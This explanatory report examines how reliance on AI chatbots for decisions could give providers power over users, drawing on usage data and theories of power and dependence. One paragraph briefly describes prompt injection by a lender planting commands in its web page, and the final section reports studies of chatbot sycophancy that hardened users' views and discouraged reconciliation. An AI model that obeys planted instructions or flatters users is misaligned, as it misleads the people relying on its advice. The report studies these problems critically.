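# Dependence on AI advice and the power it gives AI providers

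## What AI decision support is and who controls it

AI decision support is the use of an AI system to inform, recommend or draft a choice that a person or an organisation formally makes. Most people use it through a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that generates text by predicting which word is likely to come next. A few companies, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude), run the most popular chatbots. In this report, a provider is a company that trains or operates such a system and can change how it behaves. People now consult these systems before they buy, hire, vote, invest or settle a quarrel, and critics have asked whether this habit could give providers power over users.

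### From a question to an answer

A couple buying their first flat might give a chatbot their income, their savings and the price, then ask whether to choose a fixed-rate or variable-rate mortgage and which lenders to approach. Within seconds, the chatbot recommends an option, gives some reasons and names three lenders. Only the couple will sign the contract, but other people have made choices that shape the advice, most of them before the couple asked.

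The first of those choices is the training data. Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text that the provider selects, a stage called pre-training. If the text on personal finance is mostly American, the model may present the thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage, which is normal in the United States, as the sensible default to a couple in a country where hardly any bank offers one.

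At this stage, a model only continues text. A second stage, post-training, turns it into an adviser. Developers tune the model on sample questions paired with ideal answers, and then on ratings. *Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar 2024) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model generates two responses to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one according to some criteria. Developers use many such choices to build a reward model, which predicts how a rater would judge a response, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it. In a variant, a second language model replaces the human rater and judges the responses against a list of written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For the couple, post-training determines whether the chatbot commits to one loan or lays out both, how readily it sends them to a broker, and how much risk it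 treats as reasonable. Raters' preference for confident answers can lead the chatbot to commit to one loan, even if nobody wrote a rule about mortgages.

Providers can change the advice their AI gives, but they do not fully understand how they are shaping it and cannot predict every change. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, pointed out that Claude learned its principles one at a time, with no explicit training in how to trade them off. He asked whether the resulting trade-offs came from some grasp of what matters more or from accidents of training.

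When the couple open the conversation, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that they normally do not see. The provider or another business may write it. A bank that builds a mortgage assistant on a provider's model can instruct it to discuss only the bank's own loans. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI occasionally updates both the system prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The couple may therefore get different advice in June than in March, even if their question and circumstances are the same.

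Mortgage rates change too often for training data to stay current, so the chatbot will probably search the web or a database for them. OpenAI reported in 2026 that use of search in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. Whoever runs the search decides which sites and feeds it covers. Outsiders can also influence the answer. Lazar describes prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a page that the model treats as a command, because language models do not clearly separate instructions from data. A lender could try this on its own website.

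The system then ranks the options. If forty lenders would accept the couple, an answer that names three leaves out thirty-seven, and some rule or trained tendency determines which three appear and which comes first. Memory may also affect the advice. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so providers store details from past chats and feed some of them back in. If one of the couple mentioned months ago that she feared losing her job, a stored note of this could tip the advice towards the fixed rate. That might be right, but the couple may not know that the note exists.

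Last, the provider designs the screen, filters what goes in and out, and chooses whether the couple see a table, a paragraph or a button that starts an application. The answer may also be spoken, with no screen. Google says 63 percent of Gemini users talk to the app by voice, according to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever*. A spoken answer has room for only one or two lenders, so the ranking behind it matters more.

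The couple can check some of this by opening the pages that the chatbot cites and asking for more lenders, but they have no comparable way to inspect the training. Steering, which means shaping advice so that users choose what serves the provider or a third party, could happen at any of these points. But a slanted answer does not prove steering, since the bias towards thirty-year loans in the example above benefits nobody in particular.

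### Reliance, dependence and subordination

Reliance means using AI advice in a decision, whether or not the user could manage without it. The couple rely on the chatbot, but they could also go to a broker, a comparison website or a sister who works in a bank. If the chatbot became unavailable, getting advice elsewhere would take them an evening.

Dependence is reliance that a user could not end without serious losses. For example, a small mortgage brokerage might let its analysts go and build its case files around one provider's system. To leave that provider, it would have to hire people, rebuild its records and turn away clients for months. Economists call such losses switching costs.

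Subordination means that a provider can shape or block a user's choices and the user has no workable way to refuse. The brokerage would be subordinate if the provider could start favouring certain lenders, no rival system could take over in time, and no contract or regulator prevented the favouritism. If an enforceable contract prohibited it, the brokerage would still be dependent, but it would not be subordinate on this point. The definition, like some theories of power, is based on what the provider is able to do, so the brokerage could be subordinate even if the provider never interfered with the advice.

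Cases like the couple's are by far the most common, and they involve only reliance. The usage figures don't distinguish them from cases like the brokerage's, because they only count users.

### How many people use it, and for what

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a "collective" figure of 1.2 billion weekly users as of September. In August, the company claimed more than 1 billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, report that ChatGPT had over 100 million weekly users a year after its November 2022 launch, almost 350 million after two years and more than 700 million by July 2025.

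Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in August 2026, up from 650 million the previous October, Free Press Journal reported. That figure excludes AI Mode in Google Search, which also has a billion monthly users. Google's monthly totals are not directly comparable with another company's weekly totals, because a person who opens an app once a month is counted in every monthly total but only some weekly ones. Some people also have several accounts.

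Chatterji and colleagues estimate that 27% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans were related to work in June 2025, down from 47% a year earlier. The share fell because private use grew faster, but the number of work-related messages still more than tripled, from 213 million a day to 716 million. Companies also buy access directly, and OpenAI reported in 2026 that its enterprise business made up more than 40% of its revenue.

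The best evidence on how much of this use concerns decisions comes from Chatterji and colleagues, who sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model classify one message from each by what the user wanted. The model labelled 49% of messages Asking, 40% Doing and 11% Expressing. Asking grew faster than Doing over the last year of the data and reached 51.6% by late June 2025. Doing was more common in messages about paid work, at 56% compared with 35% for Asking.

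Asking covers any request for information or advice that would help the user "be better informed or make better decisions". The researchers' examples include what to look for in a health plan and who was president after Lincoln, though the second has little to do with a decision. The researchers also sorted the same sample by a US government list of work activities, which gives a narrower measure. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" accounted for 8.5% of all messages, and "Providing Consultation and Advice" for another 9.2%. Consumers sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so the first category alone would come to roughly 220 million a day.

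Even the narrow measure can miss decisions. If a manager tells ChatGPT to turn fifty applications into a ranked shortlist, the message would probably count as Doing because the manager is asking it to produce something, but the shortlist may determine who gets the job.

The larger gap is that the researchers did not observe whether users followed the advice, whom else they asked or how much was at stake. They inferred intent from the text of messages. They also left out minors, anyone who had opted out of sharing chats for training, and business subscriptions, so the data are of little use for studying how organisations decide. The researchers concluded from the pattern of use that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, but they did not measure whether it improved decisions.

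### A voice in every choice, or in some

In its strong form, the worry is that a provider influences every choice its users make. A November 2023 essay, in a collection from Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, describes a hypothetical assistant in the user's ear that suggests gifts, supplies small talk and coaches the user through salary negotiations. Users could switch it off but would seldom want to. The company behind it would learn which phrases and tones persuade best, and sponsors would pay for the result, so users would end up acting as the sponsors' agents.

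That scenario requires people to consult the assistant about nearly everything, to be influenced by its advice, and to be unable or unwilling to leave. Lazar describes a way for providers to gain power that needs less persuasion. He imagines "Universal Intermediaries", AI agents that stand between a person and all of that person's digital services. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out steps such as purchases or bookings for a user, as well as giving advice.) Whoever shapes an intermediary makes some things easy for its users and others impossible. If the couple's agent could file applications with only twelve lenders, the couple would lose the other twenty-eight as options without anyone arguing against them. Lazar considers this a real danger, but he thinks people could avoid it by running capable agents on their own machines, under their own control. They could then govern their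 dealings with technology more freely than they can now.

The weak form claims much less, only that providers gain influence over some choices, but that influence can still be serious. If 1% of those 220 million daily messages led to a different choice because of a provider's interests, over two million choices would change each day. Hardly any users would notice, though a lender that stopped appearing in the answers would notice very soon. Such influence can reshape a market even when every user is free to leave.

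Current usage is high enough to make the weak form plausible. It falls far short of establishing the strong form, because message counts do not measure what share of people's decisions involves a chatbot.

### What critics said in 2023, and what has changed

*You can see the big problem with A.I. when you use Alexa* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023) was an early popular statement of the worry that AI assistants put their makers' interests first. It reported that Alexa, when asked whether Amazon is a monopoly, said it did not know, but could easily be led to criticise the other technology giants. This is thin evidence, because it concerns one question to one assistant, and a cautious legal department might want Alexa to avoid that subject even if Amazon had no plan to manipulate customers. But Schneier, a security expert, and Sanders, a data scientist, offered it as the easy case, in which anybody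 can see whose interests come first. They were more troubled by a chatbot that plans a holiday and picks an airline, because the traveller cannot tell whether the airline was the best choice or had paid the chatbot's maker. Users did not know how companies had trained these systems or what instructions they had given them. Researchers had uncovered the hidden rules of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the rules were largely benign, but Microsoft could change them at any time.

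Some of their predictions have since come true. They expected that companies would have to make money from cheap or free chatbots, and ChatGPT now carries ads, which OpenAI says it labels and keeps separate from the answers. They also expected assistants to act for people, and in September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents that can take on "ongoing responsibilities".

OpenAI now promotes ChatGPT for a role in decisions that critics had to imagine in 2023. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), an OpenAI post aimed largely at advertisers, describes people who come to ChatGPT to choose business software or plan a renovation, and says it can help them "frame the decision, establish criteria, understand alternatives". The post is marketing and doesn't prove that the advice influences people, but it does show that OpenAI sees ChatGPT as part of a decision well before the user compares prices.

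AI advice has also become harder to avoid. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2026 that the company is merging its AI answers and traditional search into one experience, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. The couple with the mortgage, who might once have had to pick a chatbot, may now get AI advice by typing "mortgage rates" into a search box.

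### Company power and runaway AI

AI providers can have power over users without any AI system escaping human control. Lazar complained in 2024 that debate about AI had split between familiar harms, such as bias and exploited labour, and the fear of human extinction, and that it neglected the problems in between. The power of providers over users is one of those problems. The system does roughly what its provider wants, and the conflict is between the provider and the user, whereas a runaway system would act against everybody's wishes, including the provider's.

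Reducing one of the two problems can even make the other worse. Lazar credits training on human and AI feedback with making chatbots safe enough for millions of people to use, but he also describes steering a model's behaviour as a way of governing its users. Better techniques for making a model follow its developer's instructions would lower the risk of a runaway system, but on their own they would not help a couple whose chatbot comes from a company that wants to sell them a loan.

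## How dependence turns into power

A mortgage brokerage that cannot leave its AI provider without heavy losses is vulnerable, but that alone does not show that the provider has power over it. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have tried to explain how dependence turns into power, mostly without AI in mind, and they disagree about what the danger is.

### Power as the other side of dependence

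Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, complained that his fellow sociologists treated power as a personal trait, as if some people simply had it. The same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another, so Emerson treated power as a property of a relation between two parties, A and B. B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A can help B get. It falls with how easily B could get the same thing elsewhere, counting the cost of going elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim sets the two equal:

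*power of A over B = dependence of B on A*

One of his illustrations is a home builder who needs a loan. The builder depends on a lender more if he badly wants the house, and less if other lenders have money to offer. The same is true of AI advice. The couple choosing a mortgage care a great deal about the result, but they can call a broker, so the chatbot's provider has little power over them. The brokerage needs its case files every working day and has no easy alternative. Its provider could raise prices or impose worse terms, and the brokerage would put up with this until staying was worse than switching.

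Emerson said that how the two factors in dependence combine is an empirical question, and he offered no general way to measure either factor. An observer can therefore use his equation to work out which way power shifts when a rival enters the market, but not to show that one firm is twice as dependent as another. He also defined power as a potential, so the provider has it even when it asks for nothing.

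The provider also depends on the brokerage, because it wants the brokerage's fees. This gives the brokerage power equal to the provider's dependence on it, and Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage. That advantage can shift without the weaker party doing anything. In his example, two children who have only each other to play with are evenly matched until a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The other child then gives in more often. A provider likewise gains an advantage over each brokerage as it signs up more of them, because it depends less on any one brokerage's fees.

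Emerson thought that lopsided relations were unstable. The stronger party tends to use its advantage, and the weaker one looks for relief. He derived four ways to restore the balance, and an AI user could try each of them:

- **Wanting it less.** The couple may decide that the difference between the best mortgage and the fifth best is not worth the trouble, and stop asking.
- **Finding other sources.** The brokerage could keep two analysts on the payroll and test a rival's model every few months. This costs money, but it makes a threat to leave believable.
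- **Making the stronger party care more.** Emerson had status in mind, which costs the giver little and which many recipients prize. A famous hospital could let a provider advertise it as a client and expect prompt attention in return. The couple have nothing like that to offer.
- **Joining forces.** Emerson's example is organised labour. If four hundred brokerages negotiated a single contract, the provider could no longer shrug off the loss of one of them.

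People can also respond in a way that leaves the imbalance unchanged. In what Emerson called cost reduction, the weaker party changes its own values so that giving in hurts less. If the AI system handles self-employed borrowers poorly, the brokerage may come to feel that such people were never really its kind of client. The provider is then as powerful as before, but nobody at the brokerage minds. Surveys of whether users feel controlled could miss this kind of subordination.

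### Who really decides

A provider of advice can get its way without making demands, simply because users accept what its system recommends. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over a decision. For example, a board of directors may have the right to reject any plan but still approve whatever the executives propose.

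In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The boss learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Some projects are bad enough that an uninformed person would do nothing rather than pick at random. If the boss is informed, she chooses her favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, and she approves it because she expects it to be better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

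The same model applies with the user as the boss and the AI adviser as the subordinate. The adviser in effect decides whenever it is informed and the user is not, which has probability e(1 − E). If e is 0.9 and the user studies the question well enough to have E = 0.6, the adviser controls 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of decisions. If the user grows used to good answers and lets E fall to 0.2, the adviser's share doubles to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, even though the user still formally makes every decision.

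How much harm this does also depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence. In the simplest version of their model, congruence is the chance that both parties prefer the same project. If it is also 0.9, one in ten of the adviser's choices goes against the user's interest.

| What happens | User informed 60% of the time | User informed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| User decides | 0.600 | 0.200 |
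| Adviser decides, and the choice suits the user | 0.324 | 0.648 |
| Adviser decides, against the user's interest | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Nobody is informed, so nothing happens | 0.040 | 0.080 |

Control and harm both double, but out of a hundred decisions, the adviser gains control of 36 more, while fewer than four more go against the user. The user still gets the best option about 85 times in a hundred, compared with 92 before. Without any adviser, a user who knew so little would get it only 20 times. Relying on the advice is sensible, and even the drop from 92 to 85 may be acceptable given the hours saved.

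But the reassuring result depends on the congruence figure, which can change. If the provider started earning commissions and congruence fell to 0.5, the adviser would still control 0.72 of decisions, but the share that went against the user would rise from 0.072 to 0.36. In a firm, the boss has some influence over congruence because she can choose whom to hire, how to train them and what rules to set. With a commercial chatbot, the provider does the training, and users may not find out that congruence has changed.

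The same model can explain why people stop checking. Let B be the value of the best option. An informed boss gets B, while an uninformed one who follows advice can expect congruence × e × B. Becoming informed is therefore worth (1 − congruence × e) × B, and she investigates until the gain no longer justifies more effort. With congruence at 0.9, becoming informed is worth 55% of B if the adviser is mediocre (e = 0.5) but only 19% if the adviser is good (e = 0.9). Users may therefore hand over control *because* the advice is good, even if they aren't lazy and the provider doesn't deceive them. If the good adviser's congruence drops to 0.5 and users know about it, as the model assumes, checking is again worth 55% of B and they have reason to resume it.

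Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency also weaken a boss's control. A manager with too many subordinates has little time for each, and a short deadline makes a cursory review more likely. They also saw a benefit, since a subordinate who expects to get his way has more reason to investigate. That benefit probably doesn't carry over well to chatbots, because a provider's spending on its model hardly depends on whether any one user double-checks the answer.

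Aghion and Tirole note that an ignorant boss's authority is useless in their basic set-up only because her subordinate's favourite option never makes her worse off than doing nothing. If some options would do her real damage, she can withhold approval until he produces evidence that rules them out. The couple could likewise refuse to apply to any lender until they have seen its schedule of fees. This requires evidence they can verify, which a bare recommendation does not provide.

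### Power that nobody uses

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) hold that power over others can be a concern even when it does no harm. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this view to AI, using Philip Pettit's definition of domination. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices at will and without having to answer for it, even if it never does. On this view, an AI provider could still be a concern if its interests matched its users'.

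The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order. Republican philosophers think the slave is still unfree, because the master could change his mind tomorrow, and the slave, who knows it, will watch the master's moods and take care to please him. They find it absurd that Isaiah Berlin's account of "negative" liberty, which defines freedom as the absence of obstruction by others, counts the slave as free for as long as the master leaves him alone.

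Hamilton's own cases come from online advertising and social media. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window because he fears that targeted advertisements on other devices will spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he cannot control. Hamilton admits that little is at stake in this case. A brokerage that kept quiet about its AI provider's mistakes, for fear of being moved to a worse contract, would be in the same position with more to lose.

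Interference is not always domination. Pettit gives the example of an alcoholic who is grateful to the friend who locks the drinks cupboard. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that refuses to help a self-declared gambling addict place bets does not necessarily dominate that person, even though it removes an option.

AI advice easily meets most of Pettit's conditions for domination. Providers can change the advice at will, and it concerns real choices. But they may not be able to interfere with impunity. Contracts, courts or regulators could hold them accountable, and domination shrinks to the extent that they do. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated rule could even reduce domination, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials less discretion. He accepts this on the condition that the people behind the algorithm are accountable.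 For instance, a bank's customers must be able to challenge its automated loan decisions.

The republican argument is awkward because a provider's good behaviour cannot refute it. Hamilton grants that recent research has dispelled some fears about social media algorithms, but replies that their *potential* to influence people is enough. How much potential they have, though, is an empirical question. If a provider tried its hardest to steer borrowers towards one lender and hardly any followed its advice, it would have little capacity to interfere and so would dominate them little.

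Lazar rejects the republican ideal for a different reason. In *Lecture I* (2024), he argues that nobody can remove every possibility of arbitrary interference, and that trying would be undesirable. He would instead reduce the risk of wrongful interference, and treat equality between people and collective self-government as separate values. His version is easier to apply to AI providers, because any company that can repair a model can also corrupt it, so banning the ability to corrupt a model would also prevent repairs.

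### Standing in the middle

Lazar also describes intermediary power, which the relation between a boss and a subordinate does not capture. Someone who carries messages between two people has this power, because they can determine what the two are able to say or do to each other. It works from inside people's dealings, whereas what Lazar calls extrinsic power, such as that of laws and walls, sets limits from outside. People can still break a law and risk the penalty, but an intermediary can remove the option altogether. In one of Lazar's examples, Meta put an invisible boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world so that nobody could grope anyone else's.

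Something similar could happen to the couple. Suppose their AI agent sends applications to lenders in a fixed format, with no place to explain that an unpaid debt on their record is the bank's mistake. The lenders would never hear the explanation, even though nobody had forbidden the couple to give it.

People have long used intermediaries such as brokers and matchmakers, who can adapt to each client but can serve only a limited number. Law and language reach nearly everyone, but they change slowly and no single person controls them. Lazar argues that algorithmic intermediaries combine the reach of law and language with the adaptability of a human intermediary. When Mark Zuckerberg decided to reduce the spread of polarising political posts on Facebook, he could change what billions of people saw without persuading any of them to cooperate.

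Some decision support falls outside this account. A judge who looks at a computer's risk estimate before granting bail is, in Lazar's terms, using a tool for analysis, not an intermediary, because the system does not carry communication between people. The mortgage chatbot is harder to classify because it resembles the judge's tool while it explains variable rates, but once it picks three lenders out of forty, it stands between borrowers and lenders and has power over both. An agent that submits the applications is fully an intermediary.

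In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar measures power by its degree (how strongly A can affect B), its scope (how much of B's life A can affect) and its concentration (how many people A has such power over). The more people rely on automated systems, the more of their choices the systems can influence, so reliance widens the scope even where the degree stays low. Lazar gives the example of someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a percent. That person has great power over the result despite having almost none over any single voter. Emerson's equation, applied to one user at a time, would show almost no power in such a case, which is a serious gap when the system is a popular chatbot.

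Lazar does not want to abolish intermediary power, because people gain too much from these systems to give them up and because the systems can protect users from one another, as Meta's boundary does. He tests the power by asking what it is for, how its holders use it and who gave them the right to it. His example for the last test is the board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about speech. He finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its authority comes from a decision that Facebook made alone. A provider could also pass the first two tests and fail the third. Its mortgage advice might be excellent and carefully audited, even though no borrower or legislature had asked it to decide which lenders people in a country hear about.

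### Doctors, competitors and customers

A sceptic can point out that people already depend on others for almost everything. Few households could manage a month without electricity, and few patients can judge a surgeon's advice. These people are highly dependent by Emerson's definition, but hardly anyone would call them subordinate.

Emerson's account of authority helps to explain why. A dean can make a professor hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand, but they would side with the professor if the dean demanded that the professor polish the dean's car. Third parties have limited the power of doctors and electricity companies in much the same way, through licensing, malpractice suits, price regulation and duties to supply. An electricity company also can't use the current it supplies to steer its customers' decisions. A doctor can steer patients, but only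 a limited number of them, and there is usually another doctor nearby.

Whether AI users are as safe as patients depends on whether comparable rules bind AI providers, so the comparison alone does not show that they are. Hamilton agrees with a related objection, that newspapers and television have always been able to manipulate people. In his view, older media may dominate people too, but that does not excuse the new ones.

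Competition between providers is a better reason not to worry. Emerson describes a town where every builder relies on a single lender, and he expects the builders to be open to any new lender that appears. A rival AI provider makes users less dependent by giving them an alternative. It also gives the existing provider a reason to keep its advice honest, since customers who catch it slanting answers can leave.

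Users do have to notice slanted advice, though. A passenger knows when an airline is late, but the couple may never learn that a cheaper lender existed. Users with a low E, over whom the adviser has the most control, are also the least able to compare advisers. Competition among chatbots may then reward speed and a pleasant manner but do little about slanted advice. Independent testers could partly solve this problem, because one careful comparison can inform millions of people who would never have made it themselves.

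Hamilton considers the reply that unhappy users can quit, though he does not discuss competition. He answers that quitting is extremely hard because data collection is built into email and other basic services, and that people who quit must still live under politicians whom other users elected. The first point is weak for AI advice at present, since the couple can still see a broker. The second applies better, because a small lender that the chatbots leave out will lose business even if it avoids chatbots itself.

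Providers also depend on their customers, and by Emerson's equation that dependence gives customers some power. But OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly users, would not notice if the couple left. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar distinguishes a group, which has rules for making decisions, from an aggregate, which is only a collection of people. A company is a group, but its users are an aggregate and so cannot threaten to leave together. The provider depends heavily on its users as a whole but hardly at all on any one of them, so individuals gain leverage mainly by combining or by having a regulator act for them. A bank that spends millions on AI each year has leverage on its own. A seller who finds most of his customers through one online marketplace is closer to the couple's position than to the bank's.

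### When every human loses influence

The discussion so far concerns some people's power over others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a process in which humans in general lose influence, including those who run AI companies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human participation to function. A government that needs workers to tax and soldiers to recruit has a reason to keep them reasonably content. As AI takes over more of the labour and thinking, that reason weakens, and votes and purchases may also count for less.

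Emerson's equation also covers gradual disempowerment, though Kulveit and colleagues do not present it that way. People lose power over institutions when the institutions stop depending on them, whereas a provider gains power over its users when they come to depend on it. Both could happen at once if the brokerage grew more dependent on its AI system while banks grew less dependent on brokers.

The losses may reinforce one another, even if nobody intends it, since economic power shapes culture and politics, and both in turn affect the economy. The head of an AI company who leaves more decisions to AI because competitors do goes from E = 0.6 to E = 0.2, like any other user, and may end up signing plans that no human in the firm understands. In the conference version of the argument, *Position* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could also amplify institutions' existing faults, for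 example by making a company better at pursuing profit at its customers' expense. They fear that the loss of influence could become permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe.

The economist Tyler Cowen replied in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He called the argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but said he was far from convinced. He doubts that humans were ever in control. He also expects AI to be decentralised, with many human owners, since people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. He writes that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite in that way. He sees no reason why AI systems should do so either, least of all Chinese systems with American ones, and he thinks "checks and balances forever" is the likelier outcome.

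Cowen is right that the paper does not establish that AI systems would collude, but the process it describes does not seem to need collusion. Competition alone can erode human influence if each firm replaces its staff with AI because its rivals have done so. His point about cheap copies is a stronger objection to the worry about providers' power. If thousands of organisations can run their own capable AI advisers, a few companies will struggle to keep anyone subordinate.

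Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios slide towards disaster without organising or fighting back, which he finds historically implausible. He adds that people act on what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and bring it down. Fear of AI could therefore set off large conflicts long before AI had the feared effects. His criticism also applies to the subordination of users. Emerson's balancing operations are the kind of resistance that Jedlička says is missing, although Emerson left open which would occur in a given case, and cost reduction may weaken the wish to resist.

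### A loyal representative for each person

One proposed remedy is to give each person an AI representative that works only for them. It could read contracts, compare lenders, and negotiate with a bank's system at the same speed. Even people who doubt this would solve gradual disempowerment mostly agree it would help.

Their main doubt is that companies and governments would have representatives too, and better ones. Today a person who sues a large corporation faces a stronger legal team, but its members are human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. If both sides think with AI, the side that can pay for more computing power may nearly always win. The same would be true between rich and poor individuals. A company can also give all its AI systems one goal and let them share everything they know, while personal representatives each serve a different client.

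Defenders reply that AI representatives might be much better than people at finding common ground, which would make it easier for the weak to join forces. One suggestion is a public system that gives every citizen an equally capable representative and has them all debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. This would require a government willing to restrict more powerful private systems, so much of the problem would be political rather than technical. Some sceptics make the same point, arguing that people would still need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

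The proposal assumes that the representative is loyal, which is the hardest thing to secure between users and providers. A perfectly loyal representative has a congruence of 1, so it could control 72% of its user's decisions and never choose against the user's interest. But if a company builds and updates the representative, and can later change its loyalties without the user's knowledge, the user is still exposed to the company's power, even with an excellent adviser. A representative that the user could inspect and run independently would remove much of that exposure, though most people would need help inspecting it.

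## Reliance on AI in personal decisions

In theory, users give an adviser real authority by checking its advice less as it proves good. Personal decisions are a useful test of this because people choose whether to consult a chatbot about a quarrel, and no colleague reviews the outcome. Suppose the woman in the couple with the mortgage argues with her partner about whether his mother can have the spare room. One evening she asks the chatbot whether she is being unreasonable. A year later, she consults it before most serious conversations with him.

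Five changes could take her from the first habit to the second, and the evidence for them is uneven:

1. She asks because it is convenient. Users give this reason themselves.
2. She comes to see the chatbot as an authority. One experiment supports this, with some doubt about the cause.
3. It agrees with her, so she trusts it and returns. Several experiments support this, though none lasted longer than three weeks.
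4. She turns to friends and family less. Researchers have found small changes in attitude, but no drop in time spent with other people.
5. She loses confidence in her own judgement. There is hardly any evidence of this outside professional work.

Researchers have mostly studied these changes separately, so the sequence as a whole is still a hypothesis.

### Questions with no checkable answer

People may be unable to tell, even in hindsight, whether an AI's advice on a personal matter was right. A bank's paperwork will expose a chatbot's mistake about a mortgage rate, but nothing similar happens if the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her partner is manipulative. She may leave him and never learn how things would have gone otherwise. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems generally lack failure signals, the equivalent of a warning light in a cockpit,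 so users struggle to tell when they should stop and think.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, studied how people put such questions to chatbots. They separated messages that ask the model for a verdict, which they call oracle use, from messages that ask for help in reaching one. Applied to the quarrel, their scheme looks like this:

| Task | Oracle use | Other use |
|---|---|---|
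| Understanding people | Does his silence mean he is angry? | Why might he have gone quiet? |
| Judging right and wrong | Am I being unreasonable? | How might each of us see this? |
| Choosing what to do | Should I move out? | What are my options? |
| Writing | Write him a message saying I need space. | Make my draft gentler. |

In two public collections of chatbot conversations, over 90% of the personal questions about understanding or judging were oracle use. Requests about what to do or write were split roughly evenly between oracle use and other use. The scheme is strict, since it counts questions like "Am I being unreasonable?" as oracle use, even though people often ask their friends this and ignore the reply. It classifies questions by their wording, and the researchers did not observe what anyone did with the answers.

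To study change over time, the researchers recruited 52 Americans who ran their own chat histories through an analysis tool and shared the resulting labels, which covered 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026. The share of oracle messages rose (its correlation with time was 0.80), while requests for a range of options became less common. All 52 already used chatbots for personal matters, so they don't represent the average user well. The models also improved greatly in those years, and people may have asked for more verdicts because the verdicts got better.

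Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named the kind of request they made most often, and donors tended to underestimate their oracle use. After seeing their usage figures, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

Convenience probably explains much of this reliance. *LLMs as Oracles* contrasts the journey to consult the oracle at Delphi with typing one sentence to a chatbot. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults see AI dependence, making life easier was a main motive, and participants often described using chatbots for life decisions. One of the 52 data donors mentioned a habit of asking AI to decide things when under stress, then going back to working them out alone when life calmed down.

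To test whether authority matters too, Cheng, Lam and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about. Some knew they were talking to AI, while others thought they were talking to another participant, who was actually a language model playing a human. Oracle messages made up 20.0% of messages to the AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human. The model may have written differently when it played a human, which could account for part of the gap. People may also just find it less awkward to demand a verdict from a machine than from a stranger.

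People may rely on AI advice more than their opinion of it suggests. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes research in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as AI-generated, yet relied on it just as much.

### Answers that agree with the user

Chatbots tend to take the user's side, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, *Science*, 2026). One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where strangers vote on who is to blame in a dispute. The voters had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current chatbots may score differently.

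The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table gives the estimated effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

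| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source label varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Willingness to consult the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, which are closest to normal use, people who received the AI's approval felt 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, and were 13% more willing to use the AI again. A friendly tone made no difference to these judgements. Participants rated replies as less trustworthy if they thought AI had written them, but the approval influenced them just as much. Approval had more influence on participants who considered the adviser objective.

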